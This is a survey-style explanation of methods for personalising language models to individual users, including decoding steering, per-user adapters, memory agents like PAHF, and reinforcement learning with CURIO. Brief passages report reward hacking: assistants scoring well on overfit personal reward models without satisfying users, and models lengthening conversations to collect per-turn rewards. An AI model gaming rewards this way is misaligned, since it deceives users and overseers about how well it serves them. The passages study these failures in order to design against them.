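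*On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents OPAD, a method that steers a model without a reward model. At each step, OPAD runs the frozen model twice, with and without the preference in the prompt, and further raises the probability of words that the preference made more likely. For example, if adding "explain it slowly" to the prompt makes the word "extra" slightly more likely, OPAD increases its probability further.

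Both systems need someone to state the preference, whereas T-POP learns it from the user's choices between pairs of answers. Tom would pick one of two explanations, and T-POP would update its estimate of his preferences and use it to steer later answers. Zhang and He describe the method as a dueling bandit, a procedure that learns from repeated comparisons while balancing options that already look good against options it is unsure about. T-POP can start with no stored history, but it needs several choices from Tom to learn much about him.

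Steering generally achieves only part of the improvement possible from generating several answers and selecting the best. Ma, Zhang and Zhao trained a small network to score text from the frozen model's internal activations, and used it to steer only when the model was uncertain about the next token. On two of three types of task, steering worked about as well as choosing the best of two to four complete answers. On news headlines, it produced worse results than a single unsteered sample.

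### Whether steering beats examples in the prompt

*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison. Models wrote titles for academic abstracts by 126 researchers. These researchers were new to the system, which could adapt to each one using some of their earlier titles. The scores below measure, out of 100, how much the words in the models' titles overlap with those in the titles the researchers had chosen.

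| Size of model, in weights | No personalisation | Best reward-guided method | Eight retrieved examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.3 | 41.4 | 40.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 43.8 | 45.5 | 44.0 |
| 3 billion | 44.9 | 45.2 | 46.8 |
| 7 billion | 45.5 | 46.0 | 48.9 |

Steering helped the smallest models slightly more than examples did, probably because small models are poor at learning from examples. Examples helped more in models with at least three billion weights, and their advantage grew with model size. Current assistants are far larger than any of these models.

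The reward model's accuracy barely affected the text. One non-personal reward model ranked the researcher's real title above a decoy 85 per cent of the time and a personal method called LoRE did so 66 per cent of the time, but with the largest model both produced titles scoring 46.0. Rezk and colleagues also show how earlier evaluations could have missed this. The non-personal reward model scored the titles it had steered above unsteered ones in 99.9 per cent of cases, although their overlap with the real titles had risen by only half a point.

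Most reward models are trained on complete responses, but steering requires them to score unfinished sentences. This mismatch may explain part of the trouble, but it can't explain all of it, because a reward model designed to score text token by token did no better.

Rezk and colleagues left out best-of-N because they considered it too slow, so these results don't rule it out. They also compared steering against using examples, but didn't combine the two. Zhang and He put examples in the prompt and then selected among the answers, and found that selection improved the answers further. A developer should therefore start with retrieved examples, and consider a personal reward model only for users with long records and tasks that justify the extra computation.

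### Training an adapter for each user

Changing a model's weights can in principle teach it habits that are hard to describe. Training all the weights for each user would be very expensive, so developers usually train a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter. LoRA leaves each large weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, giving W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B and A together contain 65,536, or about 0.4 per cent as many.

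OPPU, an early method, gives each user an adapter of this kind. The developer collects the user's past requests and the responses they wrote or approved, then trains the adapter to make those responses more probable. When the user returns, the system loads their adapter alongside the shared model.

*Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares OPPU with other methods on HiCUPID, a benchmark of personalised conversations. An automatic evaluator decided whether each response was better than a reference response. On familiar subjects, OPPU won 69 per cent of comparisons, against 56 per cent for retrieved history in the prompt. On five new subjects, with five examples from each, OPPU fell to 50 per cent and retrieval to 38. OPPU still did better than retrieval, but its 19-point drop was the largest of any method in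 the comparison. If an adapter is trained on Ines's conversations about recipes, much of what it learns may be about recipes rather than about Ines.

Wang and colleagues' own method, Meta-LoRA, tries to prevent this by learning a good starting point for the adapter. It uses meta-learning, which means training across many tasks so that a few examples are enough for the next one:

1. The developer collects conversations from many users on many subjects, and splits each user's conversations on a subject into two sets.
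2. Starting from a common adapter, the system takes a few training steps on the first set.
3. It tests the adapted version on the second set, and changes the common adapter so that future adaptations will work better.
4. For a new user or subject, it starts from the common adapter and takes a few steps on whatever examples exist.

During adaptation, a penalty keeps the weights close to the starting point. Its strength is proportional to (1 + αH) / K, where K is the number of examples, H measures the model's uncertainty about them, and α is a constant. The adapter can therefore change only a little with one example, but much more with ten.

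Meta-LoRA won 79 per cent of comparisons on familiar subjects and 73 per cent on new ones. Besides the adapter, the full system puts a written summary of the user in the prompt and adds learned information about the subject. With only these two additions, it won 63 per cent of comparisons on new subjects, so the adapter accounts for about ten percentage points. One example from a new subject raised the win rate from 55 to 67 per cent, and three examples gave about 90 per cent of the performance reached with ten. Because its starting point comes from many users' data, Meta-LoRA combines learned personalisation with fitting to an individual.

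### Merging models tuned to different preferences

A developer can avoid training for each user by preparing a few specialised models and mixing them. In *Rewarded soups* (2023), copies of one model are each fine-tuned on a different reward, and the method then takes a weighted average of their weights:

θ = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … , where the shares a₁, a₂, … add up to 1

Tom's version might be a weighted average of two models, with 80 per cent from one tuned for patient explanation and 20 per cent from one tuned for precise figures. The method relies on the observation that averages of models fine-tuned from the same starting point usually still work. *Rewarded soups* acknowledges that this lacks a full theoretical guarantee, but proves that the results are near-optimal for rewards with a simple quadratic form.

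Merging can only combine preferences the developer has trained models for, and someone has to choose each model's share for each user. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, merging had no consistent advantage over stating the preference in the prompt. Personalized Soups, a related method, won 81 per cent of comparisons with the base model on one dataset and 68 per cent on the other. Prompting won 78 and 75 per cent, and Rewarded Soups won 59 and 51 per cent.

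### What each method needs

| Method | Access to the model | Information about the user | With no data about the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N with a personal reward model | Text output is enough | A long record of choices or writing | Cannot personalise |
| PAD and OPAD | Probabilities of the next token | A stated preference | Works once the user states one |
| T-POP | Probabilities of the next token | Choices between pairs of answers | Starts generic and learns from choices |
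| OPPU | The weights | A history of requests and responses | Cannot personalise |
| Meta-LoRA | The weights | A few examples, or a history on other subjects | Gives everyone the common adapter |
| Merging | The weights of several tuned models | A share for each preference | Works once someone sets the shares |

Only best-of-N works with a hosted model that returns just text, but it is also among the methods least suited to new users. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) warns that reward models trained on limited feedback from one person tend to overfit, and that an assistant may then learn to score well without satisfying the person. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that existing personal reward models perform poorly for new users who have given little feedback. One response is to use reward models that share structure across users.

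Wang and colleagues tested Meta-LoRA on users with no history. It won 43.5 per cent of comparisons with the reference responses, while OPAD, the next best method, won 20.7 per cent and the unmodified model won 5.1 per cent. None of that improvement can come from knowing the individual, because the system had no information about them. Meta-LoRA had learned a better default answer from other users, and Tom and Ines would both receive it on their first visit.

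## Letting a fixed model ask, remember and take correction

A system needs information from Tom and Ines to tell them apart on a first visit, and the simplest way to get it is to instruct a frozen model to ask.

### Telling a model to ask questions

*PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) measured how well this works. It turned ten existing sets of test questions, on subjects from competition mathematics to medicine and social reasoning, into conversations with users the model being tested knew nothing about. Language models wrote 100 personas and, for each pairing of a persona with a problem, a hidden list of weighted preferences, such as little technical vocabulary or plenty of analogies. This produced 1,000 conversations for each set. The simulated user answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and each conversation lasted at most five turns.

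The researchers tested 21 models, ranging from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Each model answered under three conditions: with no information about the user, after asking questions, and with the full list of preferences in its prompt. GPT-4.1 graded how well each answer met each preference, and the weighted average gave the answer's score. The researchers then calculated how much of the possible improvement the questions had achieved:

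normalised score = 100 × (after asking − generic) / (full list − generic)

Suppose a generic answer scores 3.0 for Tom, an answer written with his full list scores 4.0, and an answer written after asking him questions scores 3.2. The normalised score is then 20. A negative score would mean the answer written after questions fitted him worse than the generic one.

Of the 210 combinations of model and test set, 61 (29.0 per cent) had negative scores. Each score is an average over many conversations, so this percentage isn't the probability that a particular user will be worse off. The best combination, Gemini 2.0 Flash on competition mathematics, scored 40, so no model achieved half of the possible improvement on any of the ten test sets.

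The models asked fewer than 1.5 questions on average, and those that asked more tended to fit the user better. But when the researchers forced models to ask a fixed number of questions, asking more improved the fit on social reasoning and worsened it on mathematics and science. The choice of questions matters too. In one conversation, Claude 3.5 Haiku helped a simulated 70-year-old florist from Hanoi with a percentage problem. She wanted diagrams and comparisons with gardening. The model asked whether she would like a step-by-step solution, which she did, and used its other question to check a detail of the problem. Its final answer had no diagrams or gardening comparisons and scored 2.56, while the generic answer, which was also step by step, scored 2.82.

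Personalisation also made the models less accurate. They solved 65.2 per cent of problems when they answered generically, 61.8 per cent when given the full list of preferences, and 60.1 per cent after asking the user about them. Most of the loss therefore came from trying to satisfy preferences, and the rest came from the conversation.

The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may ask better questions. The test's standard for a relevant preference is also debatable, since three human annotators agreed only moderately about which preferences mattered for a given problem. PrefDisco's tasks are still used, for example to test CAPE, a system that learns how preferences vary across people.

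### An agent that writes and corrects its own notes

A PrefDisco conversation ends with the answer, so the model has no chance to learn from a poor one. Liang and colleagues designed PAHF, short for Personalized Agents from Human Feedback, to keep learning over many requests. It is an agent, meaning a model that takes actions as well as writing text, and it handles each request in three steps:

1. **Before acting**, it searches its notes about the user. If they don't settle what the user wants, it asks one question and stores the answer.
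2. **It acts**, using the request, the relevant notes and any answer it has just received.
3. **After acting**, it reads the user's reaction. If the user has corrected it, a language model checks whether the correction contains personal information and condenses it into a short note. The system then looks for the most similar existing note. If the two are similar enough, the model merges them into a new version, and otherwise the system adds a separate note.

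Suppose Tom asks for help with his mortgage. The PAHF agent finds no notes about him, asks how much detail he wants, and stores his answer as the note "prefers step-by-step explanations". A year later he replies to a long answer with "just the figures, please", and the agent rewrites the note.

The researchers tested PAHF, using GPT-4o, on two kinds of task. In the household tasks, a simulated robot fetched or put away objects for 40 simulated users, whose preferences depended on the situation. One user, Alex, generally likes black coffee but wants herbal tea when drowsy. In the shopping tasks, the agent shopped for 20 simulated users, each time choosing one of three products or buying nothing. A product was acceptable only if all its listed features suited the user, and many of the wrong options had just one unsuitable feature. Every task offered four options, so guessing would succeed about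 25 per cent of the time.

The test had four phases, each with 30 requests per user in the household tasks and 45 in the shopping tasks:

1. The agent starts with no notes and learns from questions and corrections, going through the same requests several times.
2. It handles new requests from the same users, relying only on its notes.
3. The users' preferences change, and the agent goes through the requests from phase 1 again, with feedback.
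4. It handles new requests under the changed preferences, again without feedback.

Liang and colleagues compared PAHF with versions that lacked some of its parts. The table gives the percentage of requests that each version handled correctly.

| | Household, phase 2 | Household, phase 4 | Shopping, phase 2 | Shopping, phase 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
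| Corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Questions and corrections | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

Corrections account for most of the improvement. Adding questions to corrections raised the scores by 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points. Questions helped more at the start of phase 1, when an agent that relied on corrections had to guess wrong before it could learn anything.

In the household tasks, the agent that learned only by asking questions did worse after the change than an agent with no memory, because its notes now pointed it to the wrong object. The agent without memory had learned nothing, so its rise from 32.3 to 44.8 per cent must mean that the new preferences were closer to what GPT-4o would guess anyway. PAHF's success rate barely changed, but its lead over the agent without memory shrank from 38 percentage points to 24.

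The shopping results look different, because every version with memory scored much higher in phase 4 than in phase 2. Recovery from the change in preferences can't explain why scores rose above their earlier level. The new preferences may have been easier to learn, or the agents may have benefited from another round of practice. An agent had three features to check and could ask only one question per purchase, so it could easily finish phase 1 with large gaps in its notes. Those gaps would also have given the questions-only agent reasons to keep asking in phase 3.

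A stronger model improved the household results but not the shopping ones. With GPT-4.1, PAHF scored 82.3 and 78.8 per cent on household tasks, and 38.3 and 67.4 per cent on shopping.

Phases 2 and 4 test whether notes about a user work in new situations for the same user. Only the beginning of phase 1 measures how well PAHF serves a new user.

### Why questions alone fail when preferences change

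The transcripts show how the questions-only agent goes wrong. A simulated user called Avery asks for their favourite drink, and the agent asks what it is and notes down the answer, herbal tea. When Avery later switches to coffee and makes the same request, the agent finds its old note and fetches herbal tea without asking, because it asks only when it is unsure. PAHF makes the same mistake once, then rewrites its note when Avery corrects it.

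Liang and colleagues prove that a system which both asks questions and learns from corrections can keep its expected number of mistakes to the order of

K + γT / mᵏ

- T is the number of requests.
- K is the largest number of times the user's preferences change.
- γ (gamma) is the share of requests that are ambiguous, meaning that even the best guess from the available information would have a substantial chance of being wrong.
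- m is the number of possible answers to each question.
- k is the number of questions the system asks about each ambiguous request.

The first term covers requests that the system treats as clear. After each change it makes one mistake, receives a correction and gets similar requests right until the next change, so K changes cause at most K mistakes. The second term covers the γT ambiguous requests. A well-chosen question with m possible answers reduces the probability of a wrong action by at least a factor of m, and k such questions reduce it by at least a factor of mᵏ.

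Suppose Tom makes 100 requests, 30 of them ambiguous, and his preferences change twice. If the system asks one question with four possible answers about each ambiguous request, the formula gives 2 + 30/4 = 9.5 mistakes. With two questions it gives 2 + 30/16, or about 3.9. With none it gives 32, of which 30 come from ambiguous requests.

The paper also gives a lower limit on the number of mistakes made by a system that ignores corrections. Suppose the right action switches once, at a random point in 100 requests, and nothing in the requests reveals when. At request 20, there is a 20 per cent chance that the switch has happened, so the system does best to assume it hasn't, and will be wrong 20 per cent of the time. At request 80, it does best to assume the switch has happened, with the same chance of error. Over all the requests, these chances add up to 25 expected mistakes. This total grows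 in proportion to the number of requests, whereas a system that learns from corrections would make one mistake.

Real systems will do worse than the upper limit suggests, because the proof assumes that users answer truthfully, that a suitable question always exists, and that a correction reveals the right action. In the shopping tasks, a question about one feature often leaves the other two unknown. PAHF also has to find the right note and apply it properly. Even after learning, it got about 30 per cent of the household tasks wrong.

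The lower limit also holds only if the system never asks about a preference it has already recorded. An agent that occasionally checked whether Avery still likes herbal tea could detect the change without waiting for a correction, but it would ask more questions, many of them unnecessary.

### How often preferences change, and whether models notice

How often an assistant should check a user's preferences depends on how often they change. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants described an experience they had planned, listed six of their preferences that it might affect, and rated these on a seven-point scale before the event and again two weeks later. After 17.5 per cent of the events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points. Some of this movement may be inconsistency in how people fill in surveys.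 Most events left most preferences roughly unchanged, so an assistant that asked about every preference after each piece of news would usually be wasting the user's time.

PAHF's simulated users also make changes unusually easy to detect, because they tell the agent both their old preference and their new one. HorizonBench tests the harder case, in which the user mentions an event but not its effect on their preferences. In one example, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice. The benchmark has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversation. The model chooses among five responses, and when a preference has changed, one of the wrong responses fits the old preference.

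All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, and when they were wrong they chose the outdated response more often than expected by chance. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8 per cent of all the questions correctly. Scores were low partly because the researchers kept only questions that five models had got wrong without the history.

Two of the newest models did no better when they received only the relevant conversations, so finding them in a long record wasn't the difficulty. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 points. This supports PAHF's practice of writing changes down, but a system can only write down a change it has detected. An assistant can't be certain from a user's new job that the user now wants direct advice. It could ask in a real conversation, but not in the multiple-choice format.

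Models from late 2026 still make many mistakes when inferring preferences from real people's lives. In *JARVIS-Bench* (2026), the strongest of 54 models, GPT-6-Astra, correctly answered 73.2 per cent of questions about users' implicit preferences. It was given each user's full history, a persona and a summary of insights from surveys.

### Acting on preferences that may no longer hold

Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, studied what an assistant should do when a stored preference becomes doubtful. Suppose a user tells an assistant that she prefers savoury food. In a later conversation she mentions trying bakeries near her home, and in a third she says she has come to like sweet things. Her stored preference is first settled, then uncertain, then revised. The assistant can act on the stored preference, ask for information,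 check whether the preference still holds, offer several options, or change its approach.

The researchers showed people 500 dialogues in five languages and asked which kind of response they preferred. They also had eight models, including GPT-5.4, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, write responses to similar dialogues.

| State of the preference | People's choices that favoured acting on it | Models' responses that mainly acted on it |
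|---|---|---|
| Settled | 90 per cent | 83 per cent |
| Uncertain | 9 per cent | 59 per cent |
| Revised | 6 per cent | 52 per cent |

When the preference was uncertain, people chose checking, asking and offering options about equally often, at between 27 and 28 per cent each. Acting on the old preference was clearly unpopular, but models did it more than half the time.

The models' weak point was deciding on an approach while writing freely. When the preference was uncertain and they had four responses to choose from, two of them suitable, they picked a suitable one 82 per cent of the time. In their own writing they used a suitable approach only 37 per cent of the time, though when told which approach to take, they followed it on 95 per cent of turns.

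Better prompts did little to fix this. Explaining the approaches, giving examples and asking the model to reason first generally made it more cautious everywhere, even where the preference was settled. Giving it an accurate history of the user's preferences had almost no effect. Since models follow specific instructions well, a developer could have a separate program decide when to check a note, for example when a newer message conflicts with it. That program would need to detect uncertainty reliably, and Dey and colleagues didn't test such a design.

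Training helped more. The researchers used reinforcement learning on four smaller open models, rewarding suitable approaches and good responses, which raised the average share of suitable approaches from 48.0 to 55.5 per cent. They then added a reward based on the models' internal activations. A small classifier used these to predict which approach the model was about to take, and the reward was higher when the predicted approaches matched the mix that people had preferred in that situation. The share rose to 65.5 per cent on personas that the models hadn't seen in training. Simulated users accepted 48.0 per cent of these models' responses, which was more than the 43.5 per cent after ordinary reinforcement learning but still less than half.

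### Deciding what to keep from a correction

A correction can contain a lasting preference along with details that matter only once. If Ines writes "shorter, and use the March figures", the agent should remember that she likes short answers and forget the request for the March figures. *Learning What to Keep* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small models on writing tasks such as emails and reviews. Texts scored higher when they matched the user's usual length and style, and lower when they carried over details from earlier requests.

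Untrained models gained almost nothing from rewriting their notes after feedback. One model's average score rose from 70.4 to 71.3, and the other two models' scores fell slightly. SkillGrain, a trained system, splits each correction into separate rules and labels each rule as lasting or temporary. It scored between 82 and 87 with the same three models. Most of this gain came from better responses. Reinforcement learning that trained only the responses scored between 80 and 85.5, so learning what to keep added about two points. The models had between 1.7 and 4 billion weights, and larger ones may sort corrections well without training.

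Storing many notes about a user can make a model less effective, even when the notes are accurate. In *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026) gave a frozen chat model a store of short preference notes and simulated 60 users, who had 43 preferences on average. Each user worked through 60 sessions of mathematics and programming. With ordinary retrieval, 44.3 per cent of sessions reached the ten-turn limit without a solution, compared with 29.2 per cent when the model had no memory. They found that retrieval returned a noisier set of preferences as the store grew, which led the model to hedge or give unfocused answers.

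Their own system, VARS, learns which notes to use from the user's next message. It represents each note by a list of numbers, v, and each user by another list, z, and ranks notes by

relevance to the request + z · v

where z · v, the sum of the products of matching numbers, is higher for notes like those that have worked for this user before. If the user replies "thanks" or "continue", the system moves z towards the notes it has just used. If the user replies "incorrect" or "redo", it moves z away from them. One version of z lasts across sessions, and another starts afresh each time to follow the current mood. A small trained model extracts the notes, but the chat model stays fixed.

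VARS reduced unfinished sessions to 26.4 per cent and cut the average amount users typed from 233 tokens to 194. It solved 55.2 per cent of tasks, against 54.3 per cent without memory, so in these experiments learning about the user mainly saved the user effort. A simpler method, in which the model summarised each session, solved 54.4 per cent of tasks and left 28.8 per cent of sessions unfinished. Much of the advantage of VARS over plain retrieval therefore comes from avoiding the harm that retrieval caused.

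Summaries can also help when a user's preferences change. In a case from *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), an agent that kept a rewritten summary replaced a user's old tastes for spicy food and pork with her new ones, while a retrieval system missed some preferences that were in its store and returned outdated ones. This is a single user's record, but it illustrates an advantage of replacing notes over accumulating them. When there are only a few known options, a program that counts successes can also adapt to changed preferences without notes. Gan and colleagues changed all their simulated users' preferences halfway through 500 rounds, and their counting program began trying neglected services again once its usual choices started to fail.

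Some preferences apply only in certain settings. A person might let an assistant send work emails without asking but want to approve every message to family. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied such preferences about how and when an assistant should ask, explain or act. The study simulated four users over four months, with 99 sessions per user and separate preferences for work and personal life. Three retrieval-based memory systems were no better than no memory at choosing the right behaviour. A memory kept in files did better, but it carried preferences from one setting into the other. Even when a model was given the correct preference, its default behaviour was hard to override.

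### Learning from choices between two answers

Tom may find it hard to explain what is wrong with an answer, but he can probably say which of two he prefers. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) presents CODuel, a tutoring system built on this idea. It uses a frozen model with six fixed personas: a rigorous prover, a worked-examples tutor, a Socratic guide, a tutor who explains by analogy, a concise cheat-sheet and a patient coach. For each question, the student sees answers from two personas and chooses one.

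CODuel selects the pair as follows:

1. A second model rates how well each persona suits the question, before anyone generates an answer.
2. The system combines these ratings with its estimate of what the student likes. For a new student, the estimate comes from the choices of earlier students.
3. It picks two personas, balancing how good their answers are likely to be against how much the student's choice would reveal.
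4. It updates its estimate after each choice. When the student leaves, their choices help it to estimate what later students like.

CODuel begins with no data and uses earlier students' choices only while they improve its predictions. The language model stays frozen, but the part that selects personas learns from many users.

The researchers scored each pair of answers by its loss, 2U* − U₁ − U₂, where U₁ and U₂ are the student's ratings of the two answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and U* is the rating of the best available answer. Suppose Tom rates the coach at 0.9, worked examples at 0.8 and the prover at 0.3. Showing him the coach and the prover gives a loss of 1.8 − 1.2 = 0.6. The system must show two different answers, so the lowest possible loss is 0.1, from the coach and worked examples, and the avoidable loss is 0.5.

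Their test, TutorDuel, used language models to play students with hidden preferences. Each of 350 students asked 24 questions. The table shows how much of the avoidable loss from random pairs each method removed, on topics and student profiles not used during development.

| Method | Eight written profiles | 350 combinations of traits | Combinations with added quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same two personas for everyone | 5 per cent | 17 per cent | 22 per cent |
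| CODuel, learning from each student alone | 30 per cent | 27 per cent | 28 per cent |
| Best competing method | 33 per cent | 38 per cent | 38 per cent |
| CODuel | 48 per cent | 44 per cent | 46 per cent |
| Best settings for each student, chosen afterwards | 85 per cent | 81 per cent | 82 per cent |

Learning from earlier students' choices helped CODuel, increasingly so as the number of students grew. Compared with the version that learns from each student alone, CODuel had 14 to 16 per cent less avoidable loss per student over the first quarter of students and 27 to 31 per cent less over the last quarter. When the researchers scrambled the data so that students no longer shared preferences for particular personas, the two versions did about equally well.

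The students were simulated, and the evidence that they resemble real ones is limited. Two of the researchers judged 204 pairs of answers as they thought the described student would. The model playing the student agreed with each researcher about 73 or 74 per cent of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 70 per cent of the time. The study didn't measure learning, and the style a student prefers may not be the one that teaches best. CODuel assumes that preferences stay fixed during a session and offers no guarantee if they change. If Tom became more confident halfway through, his earlier choices would continue to favour the patient coach until enough new ones outweighed them.

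## Training a model by reinforcement learning to discover preferences

PAHF and CODuel follow procedures their designers wrote for when to ask, what to store and which answers to show. A model can instead learn this behaviour through reinforcement learning. It practises on many users, and training makes the questions and answers that served them well more likely. If this works, the model will ask Tom what he knows about mortgages because similar questions led to better answers for earlier users.

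### The training loop

Most of these systems practise on simulated users, because training takes thousands of conversations and the developer has to know what each user really wanted. How closely such users resemble people is a separate matter. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. The developer writes a large number of user profiles. Tom's might describe a first-time buyer who wants a step-by-step explanation and doesn't know the financial terms.
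2. A language model receives one profile and plays that user. The model in training sees only what the user types.
3. The two models converse, usually for several turns.
4. A scoring program, which has access to the hidden profile, rewards the model in training for serving this user well.
5. The training algorithm uses the rewards to update the model's weights, and the loop starts again with another profile.

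Several of the systems below use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) for the last step. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and GRPO compares the reward R of each attempt with the rewards of the whole group:

advantage = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model answers Tom's mortgage question eight times. Three answers suit him and score 1, and the other five score 0. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each good answer gets an advantage of about 1.3 and each bad one about −0.8. Training makes the good answers more likely and the bad ones less likely. If all eight answers had scored the same, the model would have learned nothing from them.

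In the basic version, the model gets one score for everything it wrote. If it asked Tom a useful question and a pointless one before giving a good answer, training makes both questions more likely. A model can also raise its average score by asking everyone the same sensible questions. Bose and colleagues saw this in a model they trained with GRPO to ask questions. Much of the work on these systems therefore goes into designing the reward.

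### Rewarding good use of a given history

The simplest case leaves out the conversation in step 3. The small model that Jiang and colleagues trained on PersonaMem-v2 receives a finished history of up to 32,000 tokens and a new request, and has to fit its response to the user without asking any questions.

Some requests are multiple-choice, and a program checks whether the model picked the right one of four responses. For the open-ended requests, the model writes its own response, and three copies of GPT-5-Chat judge whether it reflects the user's preference. The researchers first trained the model for 300 steps to imitate good examples, then for about 500 steps with GRPO, using eight attempts per request. None of the users in the 18,000 training examples appeared in the test.

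| Model | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat, reading the history | 45.6 per cent | 46.2 per cent |
| Trained 4-billion-weight model, reading the history | 53.8 per cent | 56.0 per cent |
| The same small model, trained to keep a short memory | 55.2 per cent | 60.7 per cent |

Of the untrained models, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini did best on the benchmark, ahead of GPT-5-Chat, and Jiang and colleagues attribute this to their stronger reasoning. Cutting the history from 128,000 tokens to 32,000 by removing irrelevant conversations did not significantly change the untrained models' accuracy. This suggests that they struggled mainly with interpreting hints about the user, which is the skill the reward trains.

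Four-fifths of the training examples were multiple-choice and one-fifth were open-ended. Training on only multiple-choice examples lowered performance on open-ended requests by 13.1 per cent. Training on only open-ended examples lowered multiple-choice performance by 18.2 per cent and open-ended performance by 3.7 per cent. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the multiple-choice answers, which can be checked, keep the reward stable, while the open-ended answers, which are judged, teach the model to write for a user.

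The version with a memory also learned to summarise the history. It reads the history in pieces of at most 5,000 tokens and, after each piece, rewrites a memory of at most 2,048 tokens. It does this without seeing later pieces or the coming request, and then has to respond from the memory alone. The reward for the final response applies to every rewriting step, so the model learns to keep the kind of detail that tends to matter later. For example, a note that Tom once asked what "principal" means might be worth keeping, while the weather that day probably isn't. Liu and colleagues tested summaries written by a model without this training and found that they had lost most of the relevant preferences. The trained memory did slightly better than reading the full history, with one-sixteenth of the input.

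The model was tested on new users, but the same GPT-5 procedure produced both the training and test questions, so some of its gain may come from learning how such questions work. The average also doesn't show which users benefited. Untrained models chose correctly 48.9 per cent of the time when a preference matched a stereotype of the user's group and 33.0 per cent when it went against one. They did worst, at 17.5 per cent, when they had to tell the user's own preferences from those of other people in the history. A developer who trains a model this way should check whether the reward closes these gaps or mostly improves the easier cases.

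### Rewarding a model for learning who the user is

Tom has no history on his first visit, so a model that relies only on histories cannot personalise its answers to him. Wan and colleagues' method, CURIO, trains a model to learn about the user during the conversation.

Wan and colleagues give two reasons why ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble training a model to discover preferences. First, the reward arrives only at the end of the conversation, which makes it hard to learn that an early question led to a good result. Second, some kinds of user are much more common in the training data. A model can earn a fairly high average reward by serving the common kinds well, and may then stop exploring responses that would help the others.

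CURIO adds a reward after every turn. Its training loop uses four models:

- the policy, which is the model in training;
- a simulated user with a fixed type that the policy can't see;
- a reward model, which scores the whole conversation at the end;
- a user model, which reads the conversation so far and assigns a probability to each possible type of user.

The probabilities from the user model are called a belief. If the policy asks a student "Would you rather hear a story or try an experiment?" and the student answers clearly, the belief in the student's true type rises, and CURIO rewards the policy for that rise. The scoring program knows the true type because the student is simulated.

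The researchers first tested CURIO on a task in which the model acted as a health adviser, talked to a simulated user for several turns, and then recommended an exercise strategy. Success depended on knowing the user, because the recommendation had to match the strategy assigned to the user's hidden profile. The model succeeded 54 per cent of the time before reinforcement learning, 68.5 per cent after ordinary reinforcement learning over several turns, and 87.5 per cent after training with CURIO.

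### Why CURIO rewards gains in belief

Rewarding the model for the gain in the belief's accuracy at each turn is safer than rewarding it for the accuracy itself, as the conversation below shows. The user model starts with a belief of 0.5 in the true type, as it would with two equally likely types.

| Turn | Belief in the true type afterwards | Reward for the gain | Reward for the level |
|---|---|---|---|
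| 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| Total | | 0.35 | 2.50 |

The system learned nothing from the third turn, but rewarding the level still gives the model 0.85 for it. A fourth and a fifth turn would each add another 0.85, so the model can raise its score by keeping the user talking. Wan and colleagues observed conversations growing longer under rewards of this kind.

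Gains can't accumulate in the same way, because the intermediate beliefs cancel:

(b₁ − b₀) + (b₂ − b₁) + … + (b_T − b_{T−1}) = b_T − b₀

Here b₀ is the belief at the start and b_T is the belief after the last turn. The total is 0.85 − 0.5 = 0.35 regardless of the number of turns. A turn that makes the user model less accurate has a negative gain, and recovering from it only restores the previous total.

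This is an instance of potential-based reward shaping, an older technique in reinforcement learning. It gives each state of the conversation a value, called its potential, and adds a reward equal to the change in potential from one state to the next, discounting the next state's potential if the main reward is discounted. A theorem guarantees that this extra reward doesn't change which strategy is best, so the best strategy for CURIO is still the one that maximises the original reward for the conversation. The extra reward may make that strategy easier to find, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

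### Better personalisation, with a cost in quality

The second test was a teaching task, in which personalisation was only part of what made a conversation good. The model taught a topic to a simulated student, who preferred either stories or hands-on activities. Gemini then compared pairs of conversations, one from a CURIO model and one from a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, and judged which was better personalised and which was better overall.

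A model trained with one of CURIO's rewards won 75.25 per cent of comparisons on personalisation to the student but only 40.25 per cent of those on conversation quality. Rewards based on changes in potential generally harmed quality less than the others. One of them, which uses the gain in the logarithm of the belief, produced conversations that Gemini rated significantly higher in quality than those of the ordinary model.

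The logarithmic reward penalises a conversation much more heavily than the simple one for pointing confidently to the wrong type. In the example above, it gives a total of ln(0.85) − ln(0.5), or about 0.53. If the belief in the true type fell from 0.5 to 0.1 instead, the simple reward would be −0.4 and the logarithmic one −1.6.

### A reward for certainty can push users towards one type

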